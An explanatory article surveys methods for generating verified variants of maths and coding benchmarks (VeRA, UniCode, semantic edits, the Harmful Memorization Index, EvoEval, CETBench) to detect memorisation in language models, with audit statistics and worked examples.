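For a new instance of the same computation, the answer program must also reproduce the known answer to the original problem. This check catches many mistakes but tests only one set of values. If GPT-5 had left the original 2 in the apple program, so that it returned n − 2, the program would have passed by giving 3 for the original problem, but it would have given 39 instead of 24 for Maya's apples.

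Next, a language model checks each finished question for language errors, contradictions and ambiguity. It checks the question with the values filled in because a template can make sense with some values but not with others.

A hardened variant has no known answer to reproduce, so GPT-5 instead judges five proposed answers in random order. Two are the program's own answer and three are slightly altered versions of it. GPT-5 is expected to accept the program's answer and reject the altered ones, and the variant passes if at least four of the five verdicts are as expected.

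The threshold of four is meant to reject variants whose program is wrong. In that case, a judge with the correct answer will normally reject all five proposals. Only three of those rejections are expected, so the variant scores three out of five and fails. A judge guessing at random would reach four or more about 19% of the time (6 cases out of 32).

Cheng and colleagues tried the rule on 50 AIME items that people had also judged. It wrongly accepted one and wrongly rejected three. Requiring all five verdicts to be right would have removed the false acceptance but raised the false rejections to fourteen. In runs on Beyond-AIME, a set of 100 problems at least as hard as the hardest AIME problems, the rule rejected 44% of the candidates whose code had run properly.

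The test is only as reliable as its judge, which is the same model that wrote the program. In a side study, a single GPT-5.2 judge assessed 195 proposed answers to 58 hard competition problems, and only about 55% of the answers it accepted were right. When five copies of the model with different checking instructions debated for up to five rounds, 92.5% of the accepted answers were right. VeRA's judge may well do better than 55%, because it uses much more reasoning than the single judge in that study and is given the original solution, but the result is still a good reason to have people check the output.

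Six PhD-level auditors solved the finished problems without seeing the code, compared their answers with the program's, and checked that each question was clear. For new instances, they also checked that the computation was the same as in the original. A senior auditor settled disagreements and rejected any problem that remained unresolved.

### What VeRA costs and how often it is right

The table shows how many original problems led to a specification that passed the automatic checks for new instances.

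| Benchmark | Original problems | Passed on first attempt | Passed within 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 1,319 | 1,319 |
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 29 | 30 |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 27 | 30 |
| Beyond-AIME | 100 | 63 | 89 |

For the 11 remaining Beyond-AIME problems, the pipeline only restated the original. The GSM8K specifications cost about $100 in total, or less than 8 cents each, while an AIME specification cost about $11. Once a specification exists, each new instance takes one run of a small program.

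The auditors examined 220 items from the two AIME years and Beyond-AIME and accepted them all. Eleven were the restated originals, which leaves 209 new variants with no errors. That doesn't mean the error rate is zero. If a share p of all variants were faulty, the chance of finding no fault among n independent ones would be (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

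p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For n = 209, this gives a bound of 1.4%. However, variants from the same family share an answer program, so if one is wrong the others may be too. The variants came from 149 families (60 from the two AIME years and 89 from Beyond-AIME), and using n = 149 raises the bound to 2.0%. Both bounds are far too small to explain the average loss of 14 points across 16 models on the AIME 2024 variants.

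Cheng and colleagues conclude that new draws from these families need no review. This seems reasonable for an average over many families, if the auditors missed nothing. It is less safe for any single family, because the auditors saw only one or two variants of each. A program that fails for one value in twenty would probably have passed the audit.

The auditors did not check the GSM8K variants, but Cheng and colleagues offer indirect evidence of their quality. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both missed the same 28 of the 1,319 original questions, but only 10 of the 1,319 variants. When two strong models both fail an easy question, the question or its official answer often contains an error, so the variants may have fewer errors than the originals.

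Hardened variants were much less reliable. The auditors initially accepted 1,733 (75.4%) of the 2,299 candidates that had passed the automatic checks. Repairs made another 454 usable, bringing the total to 95.1%. The hardest source was AMO-Bench, a set of olympiad problems, where only 63.5% of ordinary hardened candidates passed the first audit. Among candidates that a model had picked as the hardest of up to five, 54% passed.

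The audit found three kinds of error that running the code could not reveal:

- Some answer programs mishandled whole numbers or fractions at the edge of the permitted range. They still ran and returned a number.
- Some questions had two readings, while the program computed the answer to only one.
- Some values made the intended difficulty disappear.

A harder version of the triangle problem, which replaces the right angle between IA and OI with another angle, shows how the last two can happen. If the question specifies only that the two lines meet at 60°, with R = 15 and r = 5, the angle AIO inside the triangle could be 60° or 120°. AB · AC is 600 if the angle is 60° and 375 if it is 120°, so a program that assumes one angle will mark the other answer wrong. If the generator picks 90°, it reproduces the original problem.

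The pipeline repaired such faults by correcting the program, rewording the question or narrowing the range of values, and the auditors then rechecked the results. The failure rate is probably higher because hardened problems are more complicated and there is no known answer to test the new program against.

### Expected outputs for new programming problems

The tests for a new programming problem need expected outputs. If the new instance only changes a value, such as the limit in the earlier list-adding problem, one can get these outputs by running the reference solution with the new value. This doesn't work if the variant requires a different algorithm.

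*UniCode* (Zheng, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses the model o4-mini to make new problems from 600 existing ones. The model changed a rule, raised the size of the inputs or combined two problems into one. The researchers dropped the problems that every baseline model solved, which left 492. No person had written a solution to any of them.

For each problem, models write 50 test inputs: 20 random ones, 20 meant to expose slow or careless programs, and 10 small but tricky ones. A checking program discards inputs that break the problem's rules. Three steps then produce the expected outputs.

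1. A model writes a brute-force solver, which tries every possibility. It is slow but simple, so it is easier to get right. Models also write several fast solvers, and UniCode keeps only those that agree with the brute-force solver on every small input.
2. On large inputs, where brute force would take too long, the remaining fast solvers vote. An output becomes the expected one if more than half of them return it.
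3. If no output has a majority, a reasoning model compares the two most common ones and picks one. If it can't decide, UniCode drops the input.

The brute-force step matters because a majority vote works only when the solvers make different mistakes. Suppose each of five solvers is wrong 20% of the time. If their errors are independent, three or more will be wrong at once only about 6% of the time, and they may still return different wrong outputs. If the errors all come from one shared misunderstanding, the vote is wrong 20% of the time, however many solvers are added.

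Solvers are likely to share a misunderstanding when a new problem resembles a famous one. For example, a standard exercise asks for the longest selection of numbers from a list, kept in order, in which each number is greater than the one before. One of UniCode's example edits also allows equal numbers, which changes the correct length for the list `[2, 2, 3]` from 2 to 3. In the following made-up case, three of five solvers still follow the old rule.

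| Solver | Rule it follows | Output for `[2, 2, 3]` | Output for a large list |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | Each number must be greater | 2 | 41 |
| D and E | Equal numbers are allowed | 3 | 57 |
| Brute force | Equal numbers are allowed | 3 | Too slow |

A simple vote on the large list would make 41 the expected output, and every correct program would fail the test. Checking the programs on the small list removes A, B and C before the vote, so the expected output is 57. The method still fails if the brute-force solver has the same misunderstanding. UniCode reduces that risk by generating several brute-force solvers and requiring them to agree, though they could all misread the problem.

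Zheng and colleagues checked the quality of UniCode's tests on 80 existing problems, each with about 200 programs already known to be right or wrong. The tests accepted 94.5% of the correct programs (the paper's "correctness") and rejected 86.0% of the wrong ones (its "coverage"). Correctness was 86.7% with a vote among unfiltered solvers. Filtering the solvers by brute force raised it to 93.8% and reduced failures due to shared errors from 18.7% to 5.2%.

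Adding more tests can catch more wrong programs, but it can also reject more correct ones, because the added tests may have wrong expected outputs. In a trial on 48 problems, sets of 10 tests accepted 97.9% of correct programs and rejected 77.0% of wrong ones. With 120 tests, 91.7% of correct programs were accepted and 90.0% of wrong ones were rejected.

Five experienced competitive programmers reviewed 113 of the new problems and judged 98.2% valid. The few invalid ones mostly had unclear output instructions. In a separate check of 115 problems that no model had solved, the researchers removed 9 (nearly 8%) because of misleading examples or flawed tests. Problems that no model solves are therefore more likely than most to be flawed. The process costs about 4 cents per problem, far less than a VeRA specification for an AIME problem, but it produces one problem with fixed tests instead of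 a family of problems.

Zheng and colleagues also worked out how faulty problems affect a benchmark score. If a share α of the problems is faulty, and a model passes a share p of the sound problems and q of the faulty ones, its expected score is

(1 − α)p + αq

In their example, 6% of the variants are faulty, and the model passes 80% of the sound ones and half of the faulty ones, so it scores 78.2%. If the original benchmark had no faulty problems, the model would score almost two points lower on the variants without having memorised anything.

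*AutoCode* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) uses brute force more strictly. One model writes a new problem together with a fast and a brute-force solution, and the system accepts the problem only if the two solutions agree on all the tests. Human experts found 94% of the accepted problems correct. The check can fail because two programs by the same model can agree and both be wrong.

### Problems with several right answers

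Comparing outputs fails when a problem has more than one right answer. For example, if the task is to colour the points of a network with three colours so that no two connected points match, a correct program may find a different colouring from the reference solution. UniCode avoids this by telling the model to write only problems with a single right answer.

A more general solution is a program that checks whether a proposed answer meets the conditions. For the colouring problem, it only has to compare the colours at the two ends of each connection. Zhou and colleagues have a model write three such programs, and they keep the one that does best on 40 examples, some of which contain subtle mistakes.

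Sayeedi, Sayeedi and colleagues (2026), in *Did the Problem Actually Get Harder?*, also use checking programs for problems of this kind. They start from 24 reference programs they verified by hand. A model rewrites only the problem statements, and the reference program must reproduce the output of every example in the new text. Even so, three student programmers reviewed 480 of the rewrites and found that 20 (4.2%) had changed the task or introduced an error. The researchers removed those 20, but the full set has 2,114 statements, so the unreviewed ones probably still include dozens with faults.

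### Problems that resist these methods

All these methods work only if a program can compute or check the answer. Srivastava and colleagues therefore considered tests of common sense, general knowledge and reading comprehension poorly suited to being converted into code. A question about why a chemical reaction is slow, for example, has no numbers to replace, and changing the chemicals may require a completely different explanation.

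Cheng and colleagues made 871 variants of 198 graduate-level science questions from GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice test. No program could compute the answers, so language models checked them. The researchers report results for these variants separately and do not use them to look for signs of memorisation.

Proof problems are also difficult to vary because changing a value can make the statement false. "The square root of 2 is irrational" is true, but it becomes false if 2 is replaced with 4. A proof checker can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but someone must first show that the new statement is true before it can be used as a test item.

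Some problems with numerical answers are also hard to vary. An olympiad problem may depend on an insight that works only for one special configuration, with no general formula for other cases. The program that computes the answers to new versions then has to search through all the possibilities, which is feasible only for small values, and a model being tested may be able to do the same search. Cheng and colleagues suggest this as one reason why their "hardened" versions of the AMO-Bench problems were easier than the originals.

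## What happens when a small edit makes the familiar solution wrong?

Edits that change a problem's meaning can reveal memorisation that paraphrases miss, because a recalled solution no longer passes the tests. Researchers can also compare a model's failed program with the original solution to see whether the model reproduced it.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Memorize or Generalize?*, demonstrated the difference on a model they had deliberately trained on the test. They trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a coding model from 2024, on 226 problems from MBPP+, a set of short Python exercises, together with the reference solutions. They then tested it on the originals, paraphrases, copies with scrambled words and random capitals, and semantic edits. They held another 57 problems out of the training.

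| Problems | Before training | After 20 passes | After 60 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Originals | 61.5% | 82.3% | 94.2% |
| Paraphrases | 62.8% | 81.4% | 92.5% |
| Scrambled text | 47.3% | 73.9% | 84.1% |
| Semantic edits | 44.2% | 42.9% | 42.9% |
| Unseen problems | 56.1% | 47.4% | 45.6% |

Training raised the model's score on paraphrases by about 30 points, almost as much as on the originals, but barely changed its score on the semantic edits. Anyone who tested it only with paraphrases would have concluded that it had become a better programmer, although it had become worse at unseen problems.

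The model's programs for the edited problems also became more like the original solutions, with average similarity rising from 0.16 to 0.61 on a scale from 0 to 1. Their average similarity to the correct new solutions rose only from 0.23 to 0.28. Sixty passes over the same problems is a lot of repetition, so the experiment shows that semantic edits can detect memorisation, but not how common memorisation is.

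### Changing the code before the problem

The latest version of the same paper, now titled *Evaluating Harmful Memorization in LLM Code Generation* and with Zhang as first author, builds its measure on semantic edits alone. Zhang and colleagues made one variant of each of the 378 problems in MBPP+ and the 1,140 in BigCodeBench, a harder benchmark whose tasks draw on many Python libraries. They start from the code:

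1. GPT-5 receives a problem with its reference solution and changes one piece of the solution's logic. Renaming variables does not count, and the new program should be about as hard to write as the old one.
2. GPT-5 edits the problem text to fit the new program. It keeps the same inputs and as much of the original wording as it can. If the old function name would now mislead, it chooses a similar new one.
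3. If the text and the program disagree, GPT-5 revises one of them.
4. GPT-5 then acts as a judge. It scores from 1 to 5 how well the text matches the program and how close the difficulty is to the original's, and accepts or rejects the variant.
5. The new reference solution has to pass the variant's tests. For MBPP+, the researchers run it on the official test inputs to get the expected outputs. For BigCodeBench, they construct new tests.
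6. People rate each pair by the same criteria. Unless a majority accepts it, the pair goes back for rewriting.

The new program exists before the new text, so nobody has to solve a new problem to find its answer. In one MBPP+ problem, the function must convert a whole number to binary, so 8 gives "1000". In the variant, it must return the binary digits in reverse order, so 8 gives "0001".

```python
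return bin(n).replace("0b", "")   # original
return bin(n)[2:][::-1]           # variant
```

The human raters judged 91% of the MBPP+ variants to be about as hard as the originals, 5% easier and 4% harder. For BigCodeBench the figures were 79%, 10% and 11%.

### The Harmful Memorization Index

Zhang and colleagues combine failure and resemblance in one number. They first work out how much of its original accuracy a model loses on the variants:

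relative accuracy drop = max(0, 1 − accuracy on variants / accuracy on originals)

They then measure how closely the model's programs for the variants resemble the original reference solutions. Half of this similarity comes from comparing the programs' syntax trees, which represent their structure, and half from counting the edits that would turn one program's text into the other's. The Harmful Memorization Index is the product:

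index = mean similarity × relative accuracy drop

Suppose the mean similarity is 0.6 and accuracy falls from 80% to 60%. The relative drop is 1 − 60/80 = 0.25, and the index is 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.15. If accuracy had stayed at 80%, the index would be 0 no matter how similar the programs were.

The relative drop is unstable when a model solves few of the original problems. For example, a fall from 4% to 2% would count as a 50% drop. Zhang and colleagues therefore report the index only for models that solve at least 50 of the original problems and at least 10% of them.

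A drawback of multiplying two averages is that the similarity and the failures may come from different problems. A per-item form avoids this. If the model solves an original problem but fails its variant, the item's score is the similarity between the failed program and the original solution. Otherwise the score is 0. The following two imaginary models have the same index but very different per-item scores. Each solves only variants whose originals it also solved.

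| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Originals solved | 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Variants solved | 6 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Similarity on the 2 problems lost | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Mean similarity on the other 8 | 0.525 | 0.725 |
| Mean similarity on all 10 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Index | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Mean per-item score | 0.18 | 0.02 |

Model A's failed programs are close to the old solution, while Model B's look nothing like it. Model B's high mean similarity comes from the other problems.

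A correct solution to a variant may closely resemble the original solution, since only one piece of logic has changed. For example, both binary programs above start with `bin(n)`. High similarity therefore does not by itself suggest memorisation. The measured similarities were mostly low. They averaged between 0.21 and 0.24 for four Llama models on BigCodeBench, so the differences between those models' scores came mainly from accuracy. Other similarity measures gave much the same trends.

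### Results by model size and kind of edit

Zhang and colleagues tested six sizes of Qwen-2.5-Instruct, a family of general models from 2024. They also had GPT-5 reword every original problem without changing the task or its tests, to check whether model-written text alone made the problems harder. The table shows the share of problems solved.

| Parameters | MBPP+ original | MBPP+ reworded | MBPP+ edited | BigCodeBench original | BigCodeBench reworded | BigCodeBench edited |
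|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 40.2% | 41.8% | 29.4% | 9.5% | 9.6% | 3.2% |
| 1.5 billion | 57.7% | 59.5% | 45.5% | 22.8% | 23.6% | 9.6% |
| 3 billion | 62.4% | 63.2% | 56.1% | 31.3% | 29.9% | 16.5% |
| 7 billion | 68.5% | 69.0% | 62.7% | 38.0% | 34.6% | 19.6% |
| 14 billion | 70.4% | 71.2% | 67.5% | 38.9% | 36.6% | 24.6% |
| 32 billion | 75.1% | 75.9% | 77.2% | 44.0% | 40.7% | 27.0% |

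On MBPP+, semantic edits lowered accuracy less in larger models, and the largest model did slightly better on the edited problems than on the originals. On BigCodeBench, the five models above the 10% threshold lost between 37% and 58% of their original accuracy. Their index values were 0.144 for the smallest of the five, 0.084 for the 14-billion-parameter model and 0.114 for the largest. Two Llama 4 models from 2025 also lost much more on BigCodeBench, about 40% of their original accuracy, than on MBPP+, where they lost 2% to 3%.

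Wording explains little of this. Rewording lowered scores by a relative average of 0% on MBPP+ and 5.4% on BigCodeBench, while semantic edits lowered them by 11.8% and 45.9%. Difficulty doesn't seem to explain it either, if the human ratings are right. Raters judged 11% of the BigCodeBench variants harder than their originals. If a model solved all of those originals and none of their variants, its score would fall by only 11 percentage points, but the 32-billion-parameter model's score fell by 17.

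A more serious worry is that the BigCodeBench variants have newly written tests, while the MBPP+ variants reuse the official inputs. If some of the new tests require details that the new text doesn't mention, correct programs will fail them. The rewording check would not reveal this, because it kept the original tests. This could explain some of the large gap between the two benchmarks, although BigCodeBench problems are also longer and more complicated, which makes a single changed detail easier to miss.

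The effect also depends on the kind of edit. These are the scores of the 14-billion model before and after:

| Edit | Example | MBPP+ | BigCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Component swap | Maximum instead of sum | 75.0% → 71.2% | 38.2% → 26.7% |
| Constraint change | A different bound or loop step | 64.0% → 48.8% | 40.5% → 27.0% |
| Data transformation | Take logarithms first | 70.7% → 65.5% | 39.7% → 21.8% |
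| Logic reversal | Smallest instead of largest | 72.1% → 80.9% | 44.0% → 28.0% |
| Workflow modification | An extra compression step | Too few problems | 30.0% → 18.0% |

Component swaps resemble the change from "sum" to "product" that Codex failed to handle in 2022. On MBPP+, the 14-billion-parameter model solved two fewer of the 52 problems after a component swap, while reversing the logic raised its score. Some of the larger drops are on edits that add an operation, which may make a problem harder even when a rater judges the two versions equally difficult.

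An edit that seems neutral can also require rarer knowledge. One MBPP+ problem is to find the nth decagonal number, given by 4n² − 3n. The variant changes this to the nth dodecagonal number, 5n² − 4n, so the third number is 33 instead of 27. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B solved the original and failed the variant. It may have recalled the old formula or not have learned the new one, since ten-sided and twelve-sided figures may not be equally common in training text. GPT-5 rated the two problems as equally difficult because both formulas follow from the same general one.

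### What further training does to the index

Zhang and colleagues also compared two ways of training a model further on four-fifths of BigCodeBench, and tested the trained models on the remaining 228 problems. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to produce the reference solutions. In PPO, a reinforcement learning method, the model writes its own programs and receives a reward of 1 for each program that passes every test and 0 otherwise. The results for Llama-3.1-8B were as follows.

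| Llama-3.1-8B | Originals solved | Mean similarity | Relative drop | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 25.9% | 0.192 | 0.373 | 0.072 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 27.6% | 0.409 | 0.444 | 0.182 |
| PPO | 26.8% | 0.222 | 0.360 | 0.080 |

After supervised fine-tuning, the model solved four more problems but its index was 2.5 times as high, whereas after PPO it solved two more and its index barely changed. The two methods differed in a similar way on two Qwen models, and longer fine-tuning raised the index further. Between an early and a late stage of fine-tuning, Qwen-2.5-Coder-7B's score rose from 36.0% to 42.5% and its index from 0.154 to 0.222.

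The model had not trained on the problems in this test, so it cannot have memorised their solutions during fine-tuning. The results are therefore not good evidence that supervised fine-tuning causes memorisation and reinforcement learning does not. Most of the increase in Llama's index comes from similarity, which more than doubled, while the relative drop grew by about a fifth. Similarity probably rose because the model learned the style of BigCodeBench's reference solutions, and programs in that style would resemble the unseen solutions too. PPO doesn't reward matching a particular style, so it is less likely to raise similarity.

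### From memorisation to a behavioural pattern

The March 2025 version of the paper made a stronger claim. It proposed a "memorization score" that added two quantities. The first was the average fall in accuracy across scrambled, paraphrased and semantically edited problems. The second was how much more similar the model's programs were to the original solutions than to the correct new ones, or zero if they were more similar to the new ones.

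Before any further training, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B scored 0.100, the highest of four models. The researchers suggested its earlier training might have overlapped with the benchmark. But its programs for the edited problems resembled the new solutions more than the old ones, so similarity contributed nothing to the score. Nearly half of the score came from scrambled text, which is harder to read. The model did slightly better on paraphrases than on the originals.

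The latest version drops scrambled text and uses rewording only as a control. It multiplies similarity and failure instead of adding them, so neither can produce a positive index alone. Zhang and colleagues now describe the index as a measure of behaviour, because a model that generally adapts badly to new requirements could also have a high index.

The narrower claim fits the evidence much better, but the newer index no longer compares each program with both the old and the new solution. That comparison was a sensible way to account for how often the two solutions are nearly the same.

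### UniCode's larger changes

UniCode, discussed earlier for its way of building tests without a known solution, goes beyond small edits. Zheng and colleagues distinguish five kinds of change, which can be illustrated with the earlier exercise of finding the longest increasing selection of numbers from a list.

| Kind of change | What it could mean here | Would the old program work? |
|---|---|---|
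| Narrative | A climber chooses a series of ever-higher camps | Yes |
| Constraint | Equal numbers are allowed | No |
| Efficiency scaling | The list grows from a thousand numbers to a million | Perhaps, but it may be too slow |
| Sequential reasoning | Transform the list first, then use the length of the selection in another calculation | Only for one step |
| Concept fusion | The numbers sit on the points of a network, and the selection must follow a path | No |

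A simple program for this exercise compares every number with all the earlier ones. For a million numbers, it makes about 500 billion comparisons, while a better algorithm needs roughly 20 million steps. A model that recalls the simple program will produce code that gives the right answer but runs far too slowly.

Zheng and colleagues made 132 new problems from LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of programming-contest problems. Models had done well on the originals, which dated from May 2023 to March 2024, but their performance fell by an average of 31.2% on the new problems. Some models did well with a new narrative, and an earlier version of the paper reported negligible losses from retelling the same problem, so changes of wording cannot explain much of the fall.

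The other four kinds lowered scores, and they affected models unevenly. OpenAI's o4-mini, a reasoning model from 2025, lost 37% on efficiency scaling, its weakest kind. Google's gemma-3-27b-it solved only 1.3% of the sequential problems. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the gap between its best and worst kinds exceeded 60 points.

On the full UniCode benchmark of 492 problems, o4-mini scored 70.3% with high reasoning effort, GPT-5 scored 67.7% with medium effort and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 61.6%. On the hard problems, they scored 21.6%, 18.8% and 8.5% respectively. Because o4-mini wrote the problems, it might have had an advantage on them. But when DeepSeek-R1 wrote 104 more, six models ranked in nearly the same order, and GPT-5 and o4-mini still scored highest. These scores describe a previous generation of models, all from 2025 or earlier.

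### Did the models return to the old problem?

Zheng and colleagues report that models often fell back on the logic of the original problems. They call this "seed-problem regression" and give two examples.

In the first case, the new problem combines an old problem about palindromes with another about sequences that alternate between odd and even numbers. The program must decide whether it can remove exactly k numbers from a list and rearrange the rest into a palindrome that also alternates. GPT-4o and a Gemini model reduced the task to counting odd and even numbers. For the list `[1, 2, 3]` with k = 0, the counts allow an alternating order, but no arrangement is a palindrome, so a program that only checks these counts gives the wrong answer.

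In the second case, the original problem asks for the largest product of any selection of numbers from a list of at most 12. Trying every selection works because there are at most 4,095. The new problem allows up to 200 numbers and asks for the best selection of exactly K. With 200 numbers and K = 100, there are about 9 × 10⁵⁸ selections. Qwen and Llama models still wrote programs that try them all.

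These programs use ideas that suited the old problems, but a model that had never seen those problems might write the same programs. Trying every selection is the most obvious approach, and a programmer who ignores the size limit will often choose it. Counting odd and even numbers solves half of a hard problem. Zheng and colleagues also had language models sort failed programs by cause. The main causes were choosing the wrong type of algorithm and choosing one that was too slow, but a model could make either mistake because it recalled the old solution or because the new problem was hard.

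With medium effort, o4-mini solved 66.1% of the 492 problems in one attempt and 83.5% at least once in eight attempts. The extra attempts eliminated about half of its failures. This is some evidence against memorisation, because a model stuck on a stored solution would be more likely to keep repeating it.

Choosing originals that a model has already solved also inflates the drop in accuracy, as it did with the reworded maths problems. Jo, Engelmann and Choi (2025), in *Large Language Models Exhibit Limited Reasoning Ability on Coding Problems*, took 750 LeetCode problems that GPT-4o had solved and replaced one keyword in each with a synonym. Accuracy fell to 93%, but the selection had guaranteed a starting score of 100%.

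Zheng and colleagues have some evidence that is less open to this objection. They applied their changes again, this time to the variants, to make 68 second-generation problems. Performance fell by a further 7.9% on average, with o4-mini losing 2.6% and Gemini 1.5 Flash 19.4%. They argue that the first round of changes removes the benefit of memorised solutions, so the second tests reasoning alone, which would explain why the second fall is smaller. However, it would also be smaller if selection contributed to the first fall, because nobody picked the first-generation variants for being easy to solve.

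The largest problem is still that sequential problems and fusions take more work than their originals, and evidence from older models suggests that this matters a great deal. In *Top Leaderboard Ranking = Top Coding Proficiency, Always?*, Xia, Deng and Zhang (2024) joined pairs of HumanEval problems so that the output of one became the input of the other. GPT-4 had solved both parts of 1,018 such pairs but solved only 766 (75%) of the combined problems. Recalling both old solutions and running one after the other would have given the right answer, so returning to familiar solutions cannot explain these failures.

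### Earlier benchmarks of the same kind

Those pairs belong to EvoEval, a collection of benchmarks that GPT-4 made by changing HumanEval problems and that people then checked. Xia and colleagues tested 51 models from 2024 or earlier and reported that performance fell by 39.4% on average. The figure combines five very different kinds of change:

| Kind of change | Average fall from HumanEval |
|---|---|
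| Combining two problems | 78.1% |
| Extra requirements or steps | 58.7% |
| An unusual story or setting | 50.2% |
| A small change to one requirement | 5.0% |
| A more complex task with helper functions supplied | 4.9% |

Most of the average comes from problems that GPT-4 rewrote to be harder. The small changes are better evidence about memorisation. In one, a function that counted the vowels in a text now had to count only the lowercase ones.

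The 5.0% fall for small changes is too low because it compares scores on 100 variants with scores on all 164 HumanEval problems, and the 100 originals behind those variants were easier than the rest. Compared with scores on those originals alone, performance fell by 24.0%. Xia and colleagues also found that models trained to follow instructions lost 7.6% on the small changes, while models without that training lost less than 1%. They saw this as a possible sign of contamination, but both figures use the full HumanEval score as the baseline, so they may understate the losses too.

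DS-1000, from 2022, provides more direct evidence of recall. When Lai and colleagues made semantic edits to widely copied NumPy exercises, Codex still gave the answer to the original problem in 36% of cases. It failed about 76% of the time, so the old answer accounts for nearly half of its failures. Some edits were tiny. For example, one exercise asks for the position of the 100th element in a three-dimensional array, and its variant asks for the 99th.

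They then made similar changes to the problems they were using to build DS-1000, which came from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. The work was slow, because changing "min" to "max" meant finding every mention of "smallest" and "minimum" and updating the code and tests to match. Codex's score fell 3.4 points when the changes left the solution intact, from 53.2% to 49.8%, and 9.0 points after semantic edits, from 47.2% to 38.2%. Rewrites meant to be harder lowered its score by 25.8 points.

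Codex lost 49 points when the NumPy exercises were given semantic edits, but 9 points when the Stack Overflow problems were, which Lai and colleagues believe had fewer copies online. They take the difference as indirect evidence that repetition had led Codex to memorise the exercises. The comparison is more persuasive than either drop alone, because a general weakness at handling small edits should have affected both sets. However, one set had only 20 problems, and the sets also differ in format. The exercises are single sentences, while the Stack Overflow problems average 140 words and usually include examples of the required output, which may have helped Codex notice what had changed.

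## How is existing code turned into new tests?

Semantic edits change what a program has to do, but test-makers can also create new tests from existing code without changing its behaviour. They can keep a program as it is and ask a new question about it, or rewrite it so that it looks different but does the same thing. The most ambitious method is to show the model a whole repository (all the source files of a project) under new names and in a new order, then set the same task as before.

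### Two tests from one function

The following function lists every point of a network that can be reached from a starting point.

```python
def visit(graph, node, seen):
    seen.append(node)
    for nxt in graph[node]:
        if nxt not in seen:
            visit(graph, nxt, seen)
    return seen
```

Suppose A leads to B and C, and both lead to D. Starting from A with an empty list, the function returns A, B, D, C. It uses depth-first search, which follows one path to its end before going back to try the next.

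The obvious test question is what the function returns. A test-maker could write a new question about the same program by asking what `seen` contains when a call first finishes. The call on D finishes first, so the answer is A, B, D. The test-maker can get this answer by adding a line that prints the list and running the program.

For the second kind of test, the program itself changes. The function above is recursive, which means that it calls itself. This version uses a loop and keeps its own list of points still to visit:

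```python
def visit(graph, node, seen):
    stack = [node]
    while stack:
        current = stack.pop()
        if current not in seen:
            seen.append(current)
            stack.extend(reversed(graph[current]))
    return seen
```

It also returns A, B, D, C, so the answer to the original question stays the same. A model that works through the code should get both versions right, although one may take more steps.

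In *Chain of Execution Supervision Promotes General Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) used both methods to make training material. A Qwen model wrote new questions about standard algorithms, such as what a depth-first search has on its stack after a certain step, and rewrote recursive programs as loops. The researchers compared the intermediate values in the model's worked answers with execution traces, which record what a program did as it ran, and discarded answers that did not match. The collection has 2.6 million worked examples. Models may therefore have been trained on questions much like those in a new test of this kind.

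### Which rewrites preserve behaviour?

It is safe to rename a variable if every use of it changes too, and to swap two statements if neither depends on what the other does. In the loop version above, the line that extends `stack` could come before the line that adds to `seen`. In the recursive version, moving `seen.append(node)` below the loop would change the result to D, B, C, A. If the network contained a circular path, the function would then call itself until it crashed.

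Replacing recursion with a loop is riskier, because the programmer has to do the bookkeeping that Python did automatically. Without `reversed`, the loop would return A, C, D, B.

The usual check is to run the original program's tests on the rewritten one. This catches the missing `reversed` if a test includes a network like the one above. But if every point in the test networks leads to at most one other point, the faulty version passes every test. Adding tests makes it less likely that a fault goes unnoticed, but tests can't cover every possible input, and no program can decide for every pair of programs whether they are equivalent.

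Even the correct loop behaves differently from the recursive version on long inputs. By default, Python stops a function that calls itself about a thousand levels deep, so the recursive version crashes on a chain of 2,000 points that the loop version can handle. Whether this difference matters depends on the inputs the task allows.

### Can models tell a harmless rewrite from a harmful one?

*LLMs are Brittle to Simple Code Transformations* (Oza, Govil and colleagues, 2025) presents CETBench, a benchmark that tests whether models can tell if two programs are equivalent. It has 4,800 pairs of programs that people wrote for programming contests. A pair can be two copies of one program, two correct solutions to the same problem, a correct and an incorrect solution, or solutions to different problems.

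The researchers then changed the programs in up to five steps. They used seven kinds of change, each with a harmless and a harmful form. For example, negating the condition of an if-statement and swapping its two branches preserves the program's behaviour, but negating the condition alone breaks it. They kept a harmless rewrite only if it passed all the problem's tests, and a harmful one only if it failed at least one. The harmful label is more certain, because one failed test proves that the program's behaviour has changed.

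The table shows the share of correct judgements for four models.

| Model | Two copies, after a harmless rewrite | Two copies, after a harmful change | Two correct solutions, original | Two correct solutions, after a harmless rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 98.0% | 30.5% | 78.7% | 76.9% |
| GPT-4o | 97.0% | 81.0% | 73.0% | 71.8% |
| GPT-5-nano | 98.5% | 90.5% | 71.8% | 70.7% |
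| GPT-5.1 | 90.5% | 93.0% | 57.1% | 54.8% |

All four models recognised at least 99% of the unchanged copies. Oza and colleagues stress how far accuracy falls after harmful changes, which also reverse the right answer from "equivalent" to "not equivalent". A model that calls every pair equivalent would therefore fall from 100% to 0%, as did DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B, which nearly always gave that answer. Harmless rewrites lowered accuracy much less, by between 1 and 3 points in most cases, though GPT-5.1 lost 9.5 points on the copies.

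GPT-5.1, the newest model in the table, also did worst on pairs of different correct solutions, possibly because it judged equivalence more strictly than the benchmark does. Two programs can agree on every input that a contest problem allows and still differ on others, such as an empty list. The models did not see the problem descriptions, which state the allowed inputs. Calling such a pair different is therefore defensible, but CETBench counts it as an error.

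Oza and colleagues read the models' written reasoning and found that models often rejected a harmful pair for the wrong reason, such as a harmless difference between the two algorithms. Some harmful changes were also easy to spot, such as renaming a variable but leaving at least one use under the old name. When the test left out variable renaming, GPT-4o's accuracy on changed copies fell from 81.0% to 75.5%.

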